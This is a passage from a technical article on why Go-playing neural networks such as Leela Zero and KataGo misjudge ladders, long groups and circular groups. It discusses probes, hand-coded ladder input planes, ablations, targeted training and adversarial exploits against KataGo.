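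The results for unusual lengths suggest that the network relies partly on familiar shapes, but they don't show which part of the network fails. Channel 118 might still detect the breaker in a long ladder while the rest of the network fails to recognise the chase, or the breaker signal itself might be wrong. Patching the channel on these boards would help distinguish the two cases.

The choice of lengths also affects how widely the main figures apply. The gap between 39.7% and 3.4%, and the 79.9% for channel 118, come from ladders that Du selected because the network judged them comparatively well. A random sample of ladders from games could show a smaller gap and less clearly separated roles for the channels.

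### Can a probe find the ladder itself?

Channel 118 does not account for recognising the chase, but an earlier study offers some evidence about that part of the task. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) collected about 10,000 games with written comments from the Go Teaching Ladder, a review service where stronger players comment on weaker players' games. (The name is unrelated to the tactic.) They used 9,524 of the games, with 458,182 comments, to test whether networks represent the concepts that players talk about.

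Tomlin and colleagues examined two networks. One had learned to imitate moves from 228,000 games and played at about the level of a strong club player. The other, ELF OpenGo, was trained by self-play. For every layer of each network, they trained linear probes to predict whether a comment contained a given Go term, such as "ko" or "atari".

The researchers labelled ladders, along with cuts, eyes and walls, by applying rules to the stones on the board. "Ladder" was not among the 30 terms they took from the comments. A point counts as a ladder move if it is the last liberty of a player's own group and playing there gives the group exactly two liberties, apart from trivial cases at the edge. The label marks a move that could start or continue a ladder, regardless of who would win it. In the D4 example, E4 qualifies whether the distant black stone is on J11, on J12 or missing.

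The probes are scored by ROC AUC, the chance that a probe rates a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Ladders scored by far the lowest of the four patterns in both networks, and lower in the imitation network than in ELF OpenGo. Tomlin and colleagues connect this with Go programs' trouble with ladders, and mention that their imitation network often misplayed them.

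Ladders scored lowest of the four patterns but still fairly high. The four averaged 0.96 in the imitation network and 0.98 in ELF OpenGo. Since no score can exceed 1, ladders must have scored at least about 0.82 and 0.90, well above the averages of 0.68 and 0.70 for terms from the comments. Much of that gap arises because reviewers often leave out of their comments what both players can see.

The low rank of ladders is therefore weak evidence about misread ladders. The label depends on counting liberties next to one group and involves no distant stones, so a probe could predict it perfectly in a network that never detects a ladder breaker. ELF OpenGo did better than the imitation network even though the imitation network received each group's liberty count as input and ELF OpenGo had to compute it. But ELF OpenGo was a much stronger player with a different design, so the comparison doesn't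 show what caused the difference.

Tomlin and colleagues found that the four board patterns were easiest to predict from early layers and the comment terms from later ones. This agrees with the early breaker signal in Leela Zero. Both studies are also consistent with a network that judges a ladder by combining separate clues, one about the shape of the chase and one about the path ahead. An error in either clue could make the judgement wrong, and neither requires the network to follow the moves. The comparison is loose because the studies used different networks, and Tomlin and colleagues did not test whether the networks use the information the probes found.

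### Evidence from other networks

Little follow-up work on Go has been published. Ju and colleagues studied ladders in 2024 and, unlike Tomlin and colleagues, labelled them by outcome, but they didn't patch activations to find out which activations the policy depends on. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess network, cites Du's work for its use of the logit lens and notes that Du used the lens only to measure how far each layer's output was from the final policy.

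*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* cites evidence of learned look-ahead in chess networks and of planning in networks that solve Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. A network trained on a board game can thus learn to calculate ahead without an external search, so Du's result for Leela Zero shouldn't be taken as a general rule. The paper also cites work on arithmetic in which networks reach correct answers through a collection of heuristics, even though a general method exists. Leela Zero's ladder reading looks closer to the arithmetic case. It has a compact and useful signal for simple breakers, but its judgement gets much worse when the ladder on the board is a few moves longer than usual. The extra length wouldn't trouble a beginner who had learned the general method.

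## How do hand-coded ladder features work, and what do they leave unsolved?

Programmers can use an ordinary search routine to calculate whether a ladder works and give the network the answer along with the positions of the stones, rather than wait for it to learn ladders. DeepMind did this in the original AlphaGo of 2016 but not in AlphaGo Zero, and KataGo's developer later brought it back.

### AlphaGo's two ladder planes

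The 2016 AlphaGo described each position to its policy network in 48 grids of zeros and ones, usually called planes. Most of them restate what the rules make visible, such as the colour of each stone, how recently a player placed it, how many liberties its group has and how many stones a move would capture. DeepMind added one tactical calculation, a ladder search, which filled two planes:

- The ladder capture plane has a 1 wherever a move would successfully capture stones in a ladder.
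- The ladder escape plane has a 1 wherever a move would successfully escape from one.

DeepMind also trained policy networks on fewer planes and played them against the version with all 48, first choosing moves from the policy alone and then using AlphaGo's search.

| Planes | Human moves predicted | Games won, policy alone | Games won, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12: stone colours, a constant plane, how recently each stone was played | 54.7% | 30% | 34% |
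| 20: the same, plus liberties | 54.7% | 38% | 40% |
| 48: all | 55.4% | 50% | 50% |

Adding the liberty planes helped the network win more games but didn't make it better at predicting human moves. Adding the other 28 planes helped further, but only two of them concern ladders, so the comparison doesn't show how much the ladder planes contributed.

AlphaGo Zero received no ladder or liberty planes.

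### What KataGo's network receives

KataGo's network receives 18 planes, plus ten numbers that describe the game as a whole, such as the rules. The appendix to Wu's paper lists four planes for ladders. Three mark stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder, one each for the current position and the positions one and two turns earlier. The fourth marks points where the player to move can catch enemy stones in a ladder.

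Wu defines a ladder as a forced capture through consecutive ataris that the defender cannot escape. The group may already be in atari with no way out, or it may have two liberties and the opponent can put it in such an atari.

The paper doesn't describe the search that produces the ladder planes, but to apply the definition, a program has to do much the same as the GNU Go routine from the first section. The planes are part of the network's input, so KataGo needs them for every position it sends to the network, including those deep in the search tree.

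Running the solver takes little computation in ordinary positions. Reading the D4 ladder takes a little over a hundred simple board positions, whereas a single evaluation by a network with 20 blocks and 256 channels takes about 8.5 billion multiplications. Contrived ladders with many branches could take far more computation, so a solver that runs at every evaluation needs a cutoff. Beyond that cutoff, the feature planes would contain a default answer instead of a proven one.

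### The D4 ladder in planes

In the D4 ladder, a black breaker on J11 lets Black escape, while a stone on J12 makes no difference. The table shows how the planes would represent the start of the chase.

| Position | Plane | No breaker, or a stone on J12 | Breaker on J11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4 in atari, Black to move | AlphaGo: ladder escape | blank | E4 |
| | KataGo: capturable stones | D4 | blank |
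| Black has extended to E4, White to move | AlphaGo: ladder capture | F4 | blank |
| | KataGo: capturable stones | D4 and E4 | blank |
| | KataGo: moves that catch stones | F4 | blank |

White's other atari, at E5, stays blank in both versions because it gives Black three liberties.

The two programs encode the defender's side differently. AlphaGo's network received the escaping move as an input. KataGo's network receives D4's single liberty and the absence of a ladder mark on it, and has to infer from these that Black can run.

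Both programs mark whether the ladder works next to the fight. KataGo's input planes encode the difference between J11 and J12 as a 0 or a 1 on D4 before the first convolution, so the network doesn't have to detect the breaker.

The same would be true of xela's test, in which White should play G4 only if the ladder works. KataGo's planes would mark the black stone on F4 and the move at G4 in only one of the two versions.

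The network also gets the ladder status from earlier turns. Wu doesn't explain why, but it can show what the last move changed. Suppose the D4 ladder works and Black, instead of running, places a stone on J11. D4 is then marked in the previous turn's plane but not in the current one. The network can learn from this difference that Black has just broken the ladder and that White should capture D4 before it runs. This may have helped KataGo find the reply that Leela Zero #266 missed in Dave Sigaty's example.

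Recalculating the planes at every evaluation especially helps with ladders that begin inside a variation. According to KataGo's developer, a search without a solver may read a ladder correctly in one variation and misjudge the same ladder in the next. Such a search has to solve the ladder from scratch in each of dozens or hundreds of variations, whereas a human player reads it once and rereads it only when a new stone could affect it. The developer said nobody had found a good way to give a neural engine this kind of memory. The solver makes such memory less necessary because it provides an answer even in a variation with a single playout.

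### Why liberty counts are not enough

Three more of KataGo's planes mark stones whose groups have exactly one, two or three liberties. Reading a ladder mostly means counting liberties, but these planes may not be enough on their own.

Giving the network liberty counts as inputs fixes a different error from ladder misreading. Leela Zero, which has no liberty inputs, sometimes miscounts the liberties of large, sprawling groups and misses that they are about to be captured. KataGo's developer found that, as far as he could tell, such errors disappear entirely once the network receives the counts, but he said the counts don't help significantly with ladders.

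He explained that networks can easily count the liberties of small groups, and that all the groups in a ladder are small until somebody plays it out. The hard part is learning that stones far away along the diagonal, across empty space, could matter. In the D4 ladder, the liberty planes near the fight are identical whether the breaker is on J11 or J12.

### Could the network have learned the answer instead?

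Before creating KataGo, its developer spent several months in late 2017 and early 2018 trying to teach ladders to networks that learned to predict moves from human games. His experiments are informal, but they test the explanations from the earlier sections more directly than most published work.

He first trained a network only to mark every group that was in a ladder or could be put in one. It learned this easily, needing just three or four residual blocks for ladders about ten points long, which is close to the furthest that so few convolutions can reach. Near that limit the network became less certain, especially when the decisive stone was at the edge of the ladder's path, and gave a working ladder a probability of perhaps 70% instead of 95% or more.

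This result suggests that convolutional networks can do more than memorise ladders. A small network trained directly to judge them learned to do so almost to the limit of its receptive field. Self-play engines aren't trained on ladders directly, so they have to learn the importance of ladders from moves and game results, which also reflect everything else in the game.

To extend the range, he designed a special block that passes information along diagonals:

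1. Shift each row of the board one point further to the right than the row above, so that each diagonal becomes a column.
2. Calculate a running weighted average down each column. With suitable weights, empty points hardly count and the first stone on the path counts most.
3. Shift the rows back, and repeat the process for the other diagonal directions.

A network with this block could judge ladders that extended well beyond the reach of its convolutions. When he put the block into a network that predicted human moves, that network did not learn ladders. It did predict moves slightly better, giving the human move about 1% more probability on average (an improvement of about 0.01 on a logarithmic scale), but he couldn't say what it was using the block for.

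He suspected that the training games were the cause. Strong players start a ladder only when it works, so a ladder's presence on the board is already good evidence that it works, and a network can predict most of their moves without looking for the breaker. He thought self-play might be different, since early self-play games contain plenty of ladders that shouldn't have been started.

In his third attempt, he trained the network both to predict the next move and to mark the groups in ladders. With a small weight on the second task, a network of four or five blocks learned to recognise short forced captures, such as those at the edge, but not long ladders. It learned long ladders better only when the weight was so large that its move predictions got worse.

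Supplying the ladder status as an input worked better than any of this. The network handled most ladders well, but in some test positions it still failed to capture stones in a working ladder, didn't run when the ladder was broken, or kept running when the ladder worked. Professionals rarely get into such situations, so the games contained few examples from which the network could learn how to use the ladder status.

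KataGo's self-play partly fills this gap. In 2.5% of positions, Wu has the program try an alternative move, usually drawn from the policy but occasionally chosen at random, and run a full search on the resulting position. The network therefore gets some training in refuting moves that a strong player would not make.

### What did the ablation measure?

Wu tested the value of KataGo's game-specific knowledge by training a version without it for about two days. The full version reached 1,329 Elo and the reduced version reached 1,168. At that difference, the full version would win about 72% of games. The reduced version needed about 1.55 times as much training to reach a given strength.

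The reduced version lost more than ladders, however. The experiment removed all of the following together:

- the four ladder planes
- the three liberty planes
- two planes that mark areas where a player's stones are safe even if that player passes every turn
- a number that tells the network which final scores are possible, given the board size and the bonus points for White
- a rule that, after several passes in a row, forbids moves in areas that are already safe
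- a slight preference for passing when passing and playing on would lead to the same score

The ladder planes could account for most of the 161 points or for very few. The liberty planes could explain a good part of them, since they fix another serious error and had also helped AlphaGo win games. The two effects may also not be additive, because a network given a group's liberties can make better use of its ladder status.

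The short training run makes it even harder to tell how much the ladder planes help a fully trained engine. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders late, so a solver might help most before a network could have learned them by itself, and less afterwards. But only 37.5% of KataGo's self-play games in the first two days were on the full 19×19 board. Ladders are shorter on smaller boards, so they may have been easier for a network without a solver to learn than the long ones in later training.

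A test of the ladder planes would need two training runs that differ only in those four planes, and a set of ladder positions like the one used for ELF OpenGo.

One of KataGo's general improvements addresses the problem of neglected moves without any knowledge of ladders. Wu had noticed that a good move could look bad at its first evaluation and then get no further playouts. During self-play, KataGo therefore guarantees a minimum number of playouts to each move at the top of the tree that has already received one:

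```
n_forced = √( 2 × P × N )
```

Here P is the move's policy probability, including noise, and N is the total number of playouts so far. In the 40-move ladder from the section on tree search, the run has a probability of 1% and needs 40 playouts. A search of 1,000 playouts would force only four or five, and the minimum would reach 40 only after 80,000. Without the forced minimum, the search would need 2.6 million playouts, but even 80,000 is far more than self-play allows. The solver, by contrast, supplies the answer at the first evaluation.

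### An exact answer to a narrow question

The planes show whether a capture by consecutive ataris works on the current board. A player has to choose the best move, and whether the capture works doesn't always determine which move that is.

Even when a ladder works, the attacker doesn't have to start it, and the defender doesn't have to abandon the stones. The network still has to learn from its games when those stones matter more than a big move elsewhere.

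The planes also treat each group separately. After Black plays D6 in the D4 diagram, White can save either stone in atari, D5 or E6, by extending. So the planes mark neither, although Black is certain to capture one of them.

Some chases don't fit the definition. In a loose ladder, the attacker still captures the group but sometimes leaves it with two liberties instead of giving atari. The feature planes stay blank because not every attacking move is an atari.

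A ladder can also depend on an exchange that hasn't been played yet. Suppose J11 is empty, but a black stone there would put some nearby white stones in atari. The planes mark D4 as capturable, which is correct if Black only runs. But Black can play J11 first, forcing White to choose between capturing D4 and saving the other stones. The ladder solver doesn't check J11 because it isn't part of the chase, so KataGo has to find that move with its policy and tree search, like any other engine. Once it does, the planes for the new position show that the ladder no longer works.

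KataGo's developer found that the ladder input makes the engine weaker in the rare positions where a broken ladder is worth chasing. In these positions, the attacker should drive a group across the board even though it will escape, because the forcing moves help kill a different group on the far side. Lee Sedol once played a famous game like this. When the input marks the ladder as failing, the network gives the chase a lower probability, so the search spends less effort reading it than it would without the input.

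He accepted this because he estimated that ordinary ladders are at least 100 times more common. KataGo's training later included broken-ladder positions from professional games. This reportedly made KataGo noticeably better at reading such positions without harming its play in normal ladders.

### The ladder that KataGo missed in 2021

On 15 December 2021, sunshower reported in *KataGo Ladder Blindness*, on the forum Life in 19x19, that KataGo could still misjudge a ladder badly. In a game against Leela Zero about six months earlier, KataGo, playing Black, had chosen a move that relied on a failing ladder.

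sunshower had waited before posting to see whether further training would correct the mistake. It had not. The networks of December still entered the same variation, even with many playouts, and recognised that the ladder failed only when it was too late. The highest-rated 40-block network at the time, b40c256-s1049, recommended the losing move after more than 500,000 playouts.

An earlier network, b40c256x2-s509, handled the position correctly. It was the last network from before KataGo began training on games from volunteers' computers. Both networks had 40 blocks and 256 channels, so neither depth nor width explains why the later one did worse. sunshower wondered whether continued training could introduce new blind spots. That is possible, but one position can't show whether the later networks had become worse at such ladders in general or only favored different moves in positions like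 this one.

The ladder wasn't yet on the board when KataGo chose its move. When another forum member asked where it was in the picture, sunshower explained that it came a few moves later. The planes describe only groups already in danger, so they could not include this ladder until the search reached it.

KataGo's developer replied that the position seemed to contain a deep tactic involving a ladder breaker, which the engine was reading incorrectly. He called this a misreading and "not exactly a blind spot", and said he would see whether the position could be used for training. He didn't explain the tactic. If the ladder worked move by move but White could break it with a well-timed threat, the planes would have been correct but still misleading, as in the J11 example above.

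The error is therefore evidence that half a million playouts and a ladder solver together can miss a ladder that depends on other tactics, not that the solver gave a wrong answer. KataGo should have no such difficulty with an ordinary ladder like xela's, which is already the main question on the board.

### Do current networks still get the answer?

Wu's list of inputs dates from 2020, and it's less certain what the networks of 2025 and 2026 receive. According to its notes, a small experimental network called *vibego-b7c106nbt* learned from the outputs of an 18-block KataGo network and uses 14 of the board input planes known as "KataGo v7 spatial features". It's unclear from the notes which 14 it uses, or whether the full set includes ladders.

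Good ladder play by KataGo's new Transformer network would be strong evidence that attention helps a network read ladders, but it would be little evidence if the network still receives the solver's results.

### Should an engine have to learn ladders by itself?

Adding a ladder solver goes against the aim behind AlphaGo Zero's name, which was to show that a program could become superhuman without human knowledge of the game beyond its rules. Silver and colleagues listed the knowledge the program still used, which anyone applying the method to a different game would have to replace. A ladder solver would have added to that list, and it would be useless in chess. They even let the program fill in its own eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group alive, although all earlier programs ruled out such moves.

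AlphaGo Master, a close relative of AlphaGo Zero, used the same kind of network, search and learning method but kept the handcrafted inputs. Master had beaten top professionals 60 to 0 online, and AlphaGo Zero beat it 89 to 11, so handcrafted inputs were evidently not necessary for reaching that level. The match doesn't show that they did any harm, however, because Master also started its training from human games and finished some of its playouts with fast, crude games.

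Wu estimates that KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo after the equivalent of 1.4 years on one graphics processor, compared with 74 years for ELF OpenGo. Most of this saving came from general improvements to training, while the game-specific inputs and rules contributed only a factor of 1.55. He concludes that methods like AlphaZero's can succeed without such inputs but have not made them obsolete.

The two projects also had different purposes. Supplying the answers would defeat the purpose of an experiment on learning from the rules alone, and Haoxing Du chose Leela Zero over KataGo for the same reason. People who use an engine to review their own games mainly need it to be right, and gain nothing if it has trouble with a calculation that a few dozen lines of code can do.

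A ladder solver also adds less human knowledge than AlphaGo Master's training on human games did. The human contribution is knowing that ladders are worth calculating. The solver's answers follow from the rules and don't indicate when a ladder is worth playing. KataGo still starts from random play and learns when to play ladders from its own games.

Hand-coded features are hard to extend because somebody has to notice an error, describe it precisely and find a way to calculate the right answer quickly enough for every evaluation. Ladders suit this approach unusually well, because beginners know them and nearly every move in them is forced. The tactic that KataGo missed in 2021 would be much harder to encode as an input plane, since the solver would have to consider threats anywhere on the board.

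## Which other long-distance positions do the networks misread?

An appendix to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* lists the known failures of Go programs, drawing largely on discussions with KataGo's developer, David Wu. Besides ladders, it covers the liberties of very large groups, groups that form a closed loop, some extremely complicated openings, and mirror Go, in which one player copies the other's moves on the opposite side of the board.

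Large groups and loops resemble ladders, because the network has to combine information from points that are far apart. The openings and mirror Go have little to do with distance. The openings depend on a few unusual moves, and KataGo learned them after its training included a large collection of variations. Mirror Go spans the board, but an engine can beat it without recognising the copying, because a long game offers many chances for a good move that also breaks the symmetry.

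### One liberty at the far end

Leela Zero miscounts the liberties of some large groups, even though counting liberties requires no reading ahead. A program can start at any stone of a group, visit every stone connected to it, and count each empty neighbouring point once. Commenting on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Wu pointed to examples in issue 877 of Leela Zero's public issue tracker, where the engine fails to recognize that a group is in atari or that a certain move would put it in atari.

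This example shows why the count can be hard for a network. X is Black, O is White, and it is Black's turn. The diagram shows only the bottom three rows, and the rest of the board is empty.

```
    A B C D E F G H J K L M N O P Q R S T
 3  . . . . . . . . . . O O O . X X X . .
 2  O O O O O O O O O O O . O X X . X X X
 1  . X X X X X X X X X X X X O O O O O .
```

Black has twelve stones on the bottom edge, with liberties at A1 and M2. White's five stones next to them also have two liberties, at Q2 and T1. The groups above have too many liberties to be in danger. Black plays T1, White fills A1 or M2, and Black captures the five white stones by playing Q2.

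With a white stone on A1, the long black group is one liberty short and already in atari. If Black plays T1, White plays M2 and captures all twelve stones. Black can't save them by playing M2 either, because that fills the group's last liberty.

A1 is 18 points from T1, so a stone on A1 can affect the numbers computed at T1 through the convolutions only after nine residual blocks. From C1 to K1, every black stone has the same immediate surroundings whether or not White holds A1. To count stone by stone, the network would have to carry a running total through all these identical points. In *Leela Zero Stuck*, the contributor yoyoma argued that passing "one liberty here" or "two liberties here" along a very long group is as hard for a network as reading a ladder.

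A winding group can be even harder to read than a ladder, which crosses the board in at most 18 diagonal steps. A group of 60 stones that doubles back several times may need more than 50 steps from one end to the other. Convolutions can carry information straight across the gaps, but the network must also determine whether a distant liberty belongs to the same group. A 20-block network has only 41 convolutions, so it couldn't follow such a group stone by stone from end to end, even though its receptive field covers the whole board.

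The tree search can correct the miscount in the example by trying M2, but a network that counts two liberties is unlikely to give that move a high probability.

Distance isn't always the cause of liberty mistakes. *Is it so hard for LZ to understand this?*, a thread on Life in 19x19, describes a game in which Leela Zero #203 estimated its chance of beating another engine, PhoenixGo, at up to 90%. Its preferred move was an atari that also filled one of its own liberties. After 10,000 playouts it still missed the danger, even though the threat came right after Black's answer to the atari.

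### What do the networks count instead?

Wu attributes the miscounts to the networks' reliance on "heuristics on top of heuristics" instead of a general method. The positions where these heuristics fail are too rare for training to correct every mistake. He infers this from the networks' errors and did not trace the calculation inside a network.

Wu also doubts that a network mainly computes the literal number of liberties. Strong players care more about how many moves the opponent would need to capture a group, which he calls the group's "fighting liberties". If a group has two liberties but the opponent must make a connection before safely filling one of them, capturing the group takes three moves, so it has three fighting liberties. The number can also depend on which enemy group it is fighting, and a ko can make the number something other than a whole number.

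A network that estimates fighting liberties may therefore judge most fights well without learning to count them exactly. But in the example above, the two counts are equal, and an error of one liberty loses twelve stones.

Groups that form a large circle cause a different error. In *Ars Technica article about go*, a Life in 19x19 thread, Wu suggests that networks do something like walking along a group in every direction and adding up its liberties or eyes. This would work on more than 99.9% of natural positions, but would count the same liberties or eyes repeatedly in a large circle. Ju and colleagues tested their two ten-block networks on 24 games with circular groups. The mean squared error in judging the groups' fate was 2.58 for the residual network and 1.07 for ResTNet, their network with Transformer blocks. A program trained to exploit such groups succeeded in 70.44% of games against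 the residual network and 23.91% against ResTNet.

### A fight across the whole board

Inoue Dosetsu Inseki, then the strongest recognised player in Japan, compiled the problem collection Igo Hatsuyoron in 1713 and probably composed many of its problems. Many players consider the 120th the hardest ever composed. Black moves first, and the task is to find the final score if both sides play perfectly. People have spent years studying the problem and published books about it without settling the answer.

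According to Jane Street, a trading firm that ran KataGo's early training, the problem is so difficult because its variations include enormous trades and races between huge groups in which a single liberty matters, and because an early choice can have effects 100 moves later. As far as the firm knew, every earlier engine had failed almost completely at the problem, including the version of KataGo from that June, which was about as strong as ELF OpenGo.

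According to Jane Street, the shapes are so unusual that the engines miss key moves, and the fights are so precise that general knowledge from ordinary games isn't enough. As with ladders, a low policy probability or a misleading value can then keep the search from finding the right move.

Wu then trained KataGo on the problem for a week, starting from the June network and using 28 graphics processors. About 70% of the self-play games began from positions in the problem. The rest were ordinary games, to keep the network good at normal Go.

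About one in six of the games devoted to the problem began from the original position. The others began from positions within earlier human solutions or KataGo's preferred variations. Wu chose these so that early and late positions were about equally common. Late positions would otherwise have dominated, because the number of variations grows quickly as play continues.

Wu gave KataGo no information about which moves people thought were best, but adjusted the bonus points in each game so that KataGo's current estimate of the position was roughly even, with a little random variation. A player then had to get the score right to win, whereas in an ordinary game an engine that is far ahead can lose a few points and still win.

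Progress was slow. The guzumi, one of the strangest moves people had found, became one of KataGo's preferred moves only in the last few days. By the end, the network responded to differences of a single liberty in the main fights. It confirmed most of the surprising tactics in the human solutions and found what seem to be a few mistakes in their side variations.

KataGo also suggested three changes to the main line. The best human solution had Black winning by 3 points, while KataGo estimated that White would win by 2, or at least by 1. Part of this uncertainty arises because the problem assumes Japanese scoring, which KataGo didn't yet support and which often gives a result one point different from the scoring it used.

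The new solution isn't a proof. Early human analysis supported the new moves, but KataGo still misjudged some variations by a large margin, and sometimes needed tens of thousands of playouts to settle on a good move. Shih, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers*, still describe attempts to analyse the problem with programs like AlphaZero as inconclusive. (This Wu is Ti-Rong Wu, not KataGo's developer.)

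KataGo's agreement with the human solutions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because many of its training games started from positions in those solutions. It still had to learn which moves were good, but people had already chosen many of the positions it explored. Jane Street calls the experiment informal and leaves open whether training only from the original position would have worked.

### An easy rule that KataGo fails to follow

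A position can be hard for an engine even when following a simple rule is enough to win. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* includes a hand-made position in which Black has several separate columns of stones. If Black connects them all, they surround a large white group, which Black can then capture to win.

When White plays between two columns, Black should connect those two at once. If White plays elsewhere, Black can connect any two. A person can easily follow this rule to the end, but when KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games. The paper suggests that the difficulty is having to respond correctly every time over a long sequence.

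Facebook's argument about long sequences fits this position better than it fits ladders, because each mistake is a move in the actual game rather than one the search can try and reject. If Black needed ten correct replies and had a 5% chance of getting each one wrong, it would fail about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95^10).

### How similar are these errors to misread ladders?

The cases differ in whether a short exact method exists, how far information has to travel, and how often self-play produces useful examples.

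| Position | Short exact method | Distance | Frequency in self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder | Yes, for ordinary ladders | Along a diagonal, up to 18 points | Threatened ladders are common, long ones that players finish are rare |
| Large group short of liberties | Yes, count each empty neighbour once | Along the group, sometimes more than 50 steps | Large groups are common, decisive miscounts are rare |
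| Circular group | Yes for liberties, not for life and death in general | Around the loop | Very rare |
| Igo Hatsuyoron 120 | None known | Across the board, with effects up to 100 moves later | Practically absent from ordinary games |
| Hand-made board with columns | Yes, answer each threat to separate two columns | Across all the columns | Practically absent |

The frequencies are rough judgements, since none of these sources counts the positions in self-play games.

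Liberty counting is the closest match to ladders. A few lines of code can solve either exactly, but a network has to pass information through many layers to reach the answer. Reading a ladder also requires playing out future moves, whereas counting liberties uses only what is already on the board. The need to look ahead therefore can't be the only reason networks have trouble with long-distance positions.

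Igo Hatsuyoron 120 is much less like a ladder. A perfect liberty count would help with its races, but a player would still have to find the strange moves and compare the trades. A beginner can't solve it, so it is less surprising that an engine fails there than that it misreads a ladder.

### Do the same remedies work?

KataGo's liberty planes apparently fixed the miscounting. In the example, they mark all twelve black stones as having either one liberty or two, so the liberty count is available next to the fight.

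The liberty planes aren't enough for circular groups. The adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo, which already received these planes and used 4,096 visits per move. One likely reason is that the planes only mark groups with one, two or three liberties. If a circular group has eight, the network still has to estimate the number, and by the time the planes mark the group, it may be too late to save it. Wu also thinks networks count the eyes of these groups more than once, which liberty inputs wouldn't correct. Two separate eyes normally keep a group alive whatever surrounds it, so overcounting eyes can make a group in danger look safe.

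A life-and-death solver could supply more information, but it would be far too slow to run at every evaluation. Shih and colleagues studied solvers that look for a proof and also work out a relevance zone, an area containing everything the proof depends on, so stones outside it can change without affecting the result. The better solver proved 83 of 106 textbook problems within five minutes each, typically enough time to search about 200,000 positions.

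The zones also show that a small problem can involve distant points. In one problem, Black had only three stones, but the zone extended well beyond the fight, partly because the solver kept giving atari when a delayed atari would have used less space. Even so, a search area marked out by hand would have had to include some of the upper right. In another problem, the zone stretched into an area that the book didn't show. A programmer therefore can't safely speed up such a solver by limiting it to the points around the fight.

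Targeted training is more flexible because nobody has to write a method for finding the answer. It helped with both Igo Hatsuyoron 120 and circular groups. About 70% of the games in KataGo's special run came from Igo Hatsuyoron 120, while Wu expected only about 0.08% of games in KataGo's regular training to involve the circular positions he added in December 2022.

Even this small share had a large effect. Before the change, the adversary won all 50 games against a 60-block KataGo network using 200 visits per move. Five months later, it won only 118 of 2,000 games against a newer 60-block network that played without search. But after further training against the newer networks, the adversary won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, and 17.5% when it used 100,000. It still exploited a circular group, though in the game the paper shows, the group was in the middle of one side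 instead of in the corner. KataGo had become much better at handling the original attack but still couldn't judge loops with full reliability.

The same limitation could apply to ladders and liberties. Training on more positions might fix the common cases but leave errors in unusual ones. A ladder solver or a liberty counter gives an exact answer however unusual the position is.

Attention may help with circular groups as well as ladders, but the drop in mean squared error from 2.58 to 1.07 that Ju and colleagues found still leaves a large error. The networks predicted ownership on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black, so predicting 0, which favors neither side, for every stone that one side ends up owning would give an error of 1. ResTNet's average was no better than that. Its predictions may have been confident and correct for most groups but confident and wrong for the rest, which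 would fit its much better record against the adversary.

Attention also doesn't count liberties automatically. It produces an average, so a network would still have to convert that into a total and identify which liberties belong to the group. Ju and colleagues didn't test ordinary large groups or Igo Hatsuyoron 120, so their results don't show how much attention would help in those positions.

Before KataGo, Wu tried a more direct connection in networks that learned from human games. He added a layer that took the highest value of a feature anywhere in a group and passed it to every stone in that group. The layer helped the networks with positions where a group had to make a second eye far from the first, and with long capturing races. A small network without the layer had missed the necessary move if the move was too far away.

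The layer didn't make the network noticeably stronger overall. The version with one layer won 292 of 600 games against the old network. Wu thought the positions it improved might be too rare to matter much, or that the new layer might have made the rest of the network worse. Dilated convolutions, with their wider spacing, helped with the same kinds of positions, but any gain in playing strength was about the size of the random difference between two training runs.
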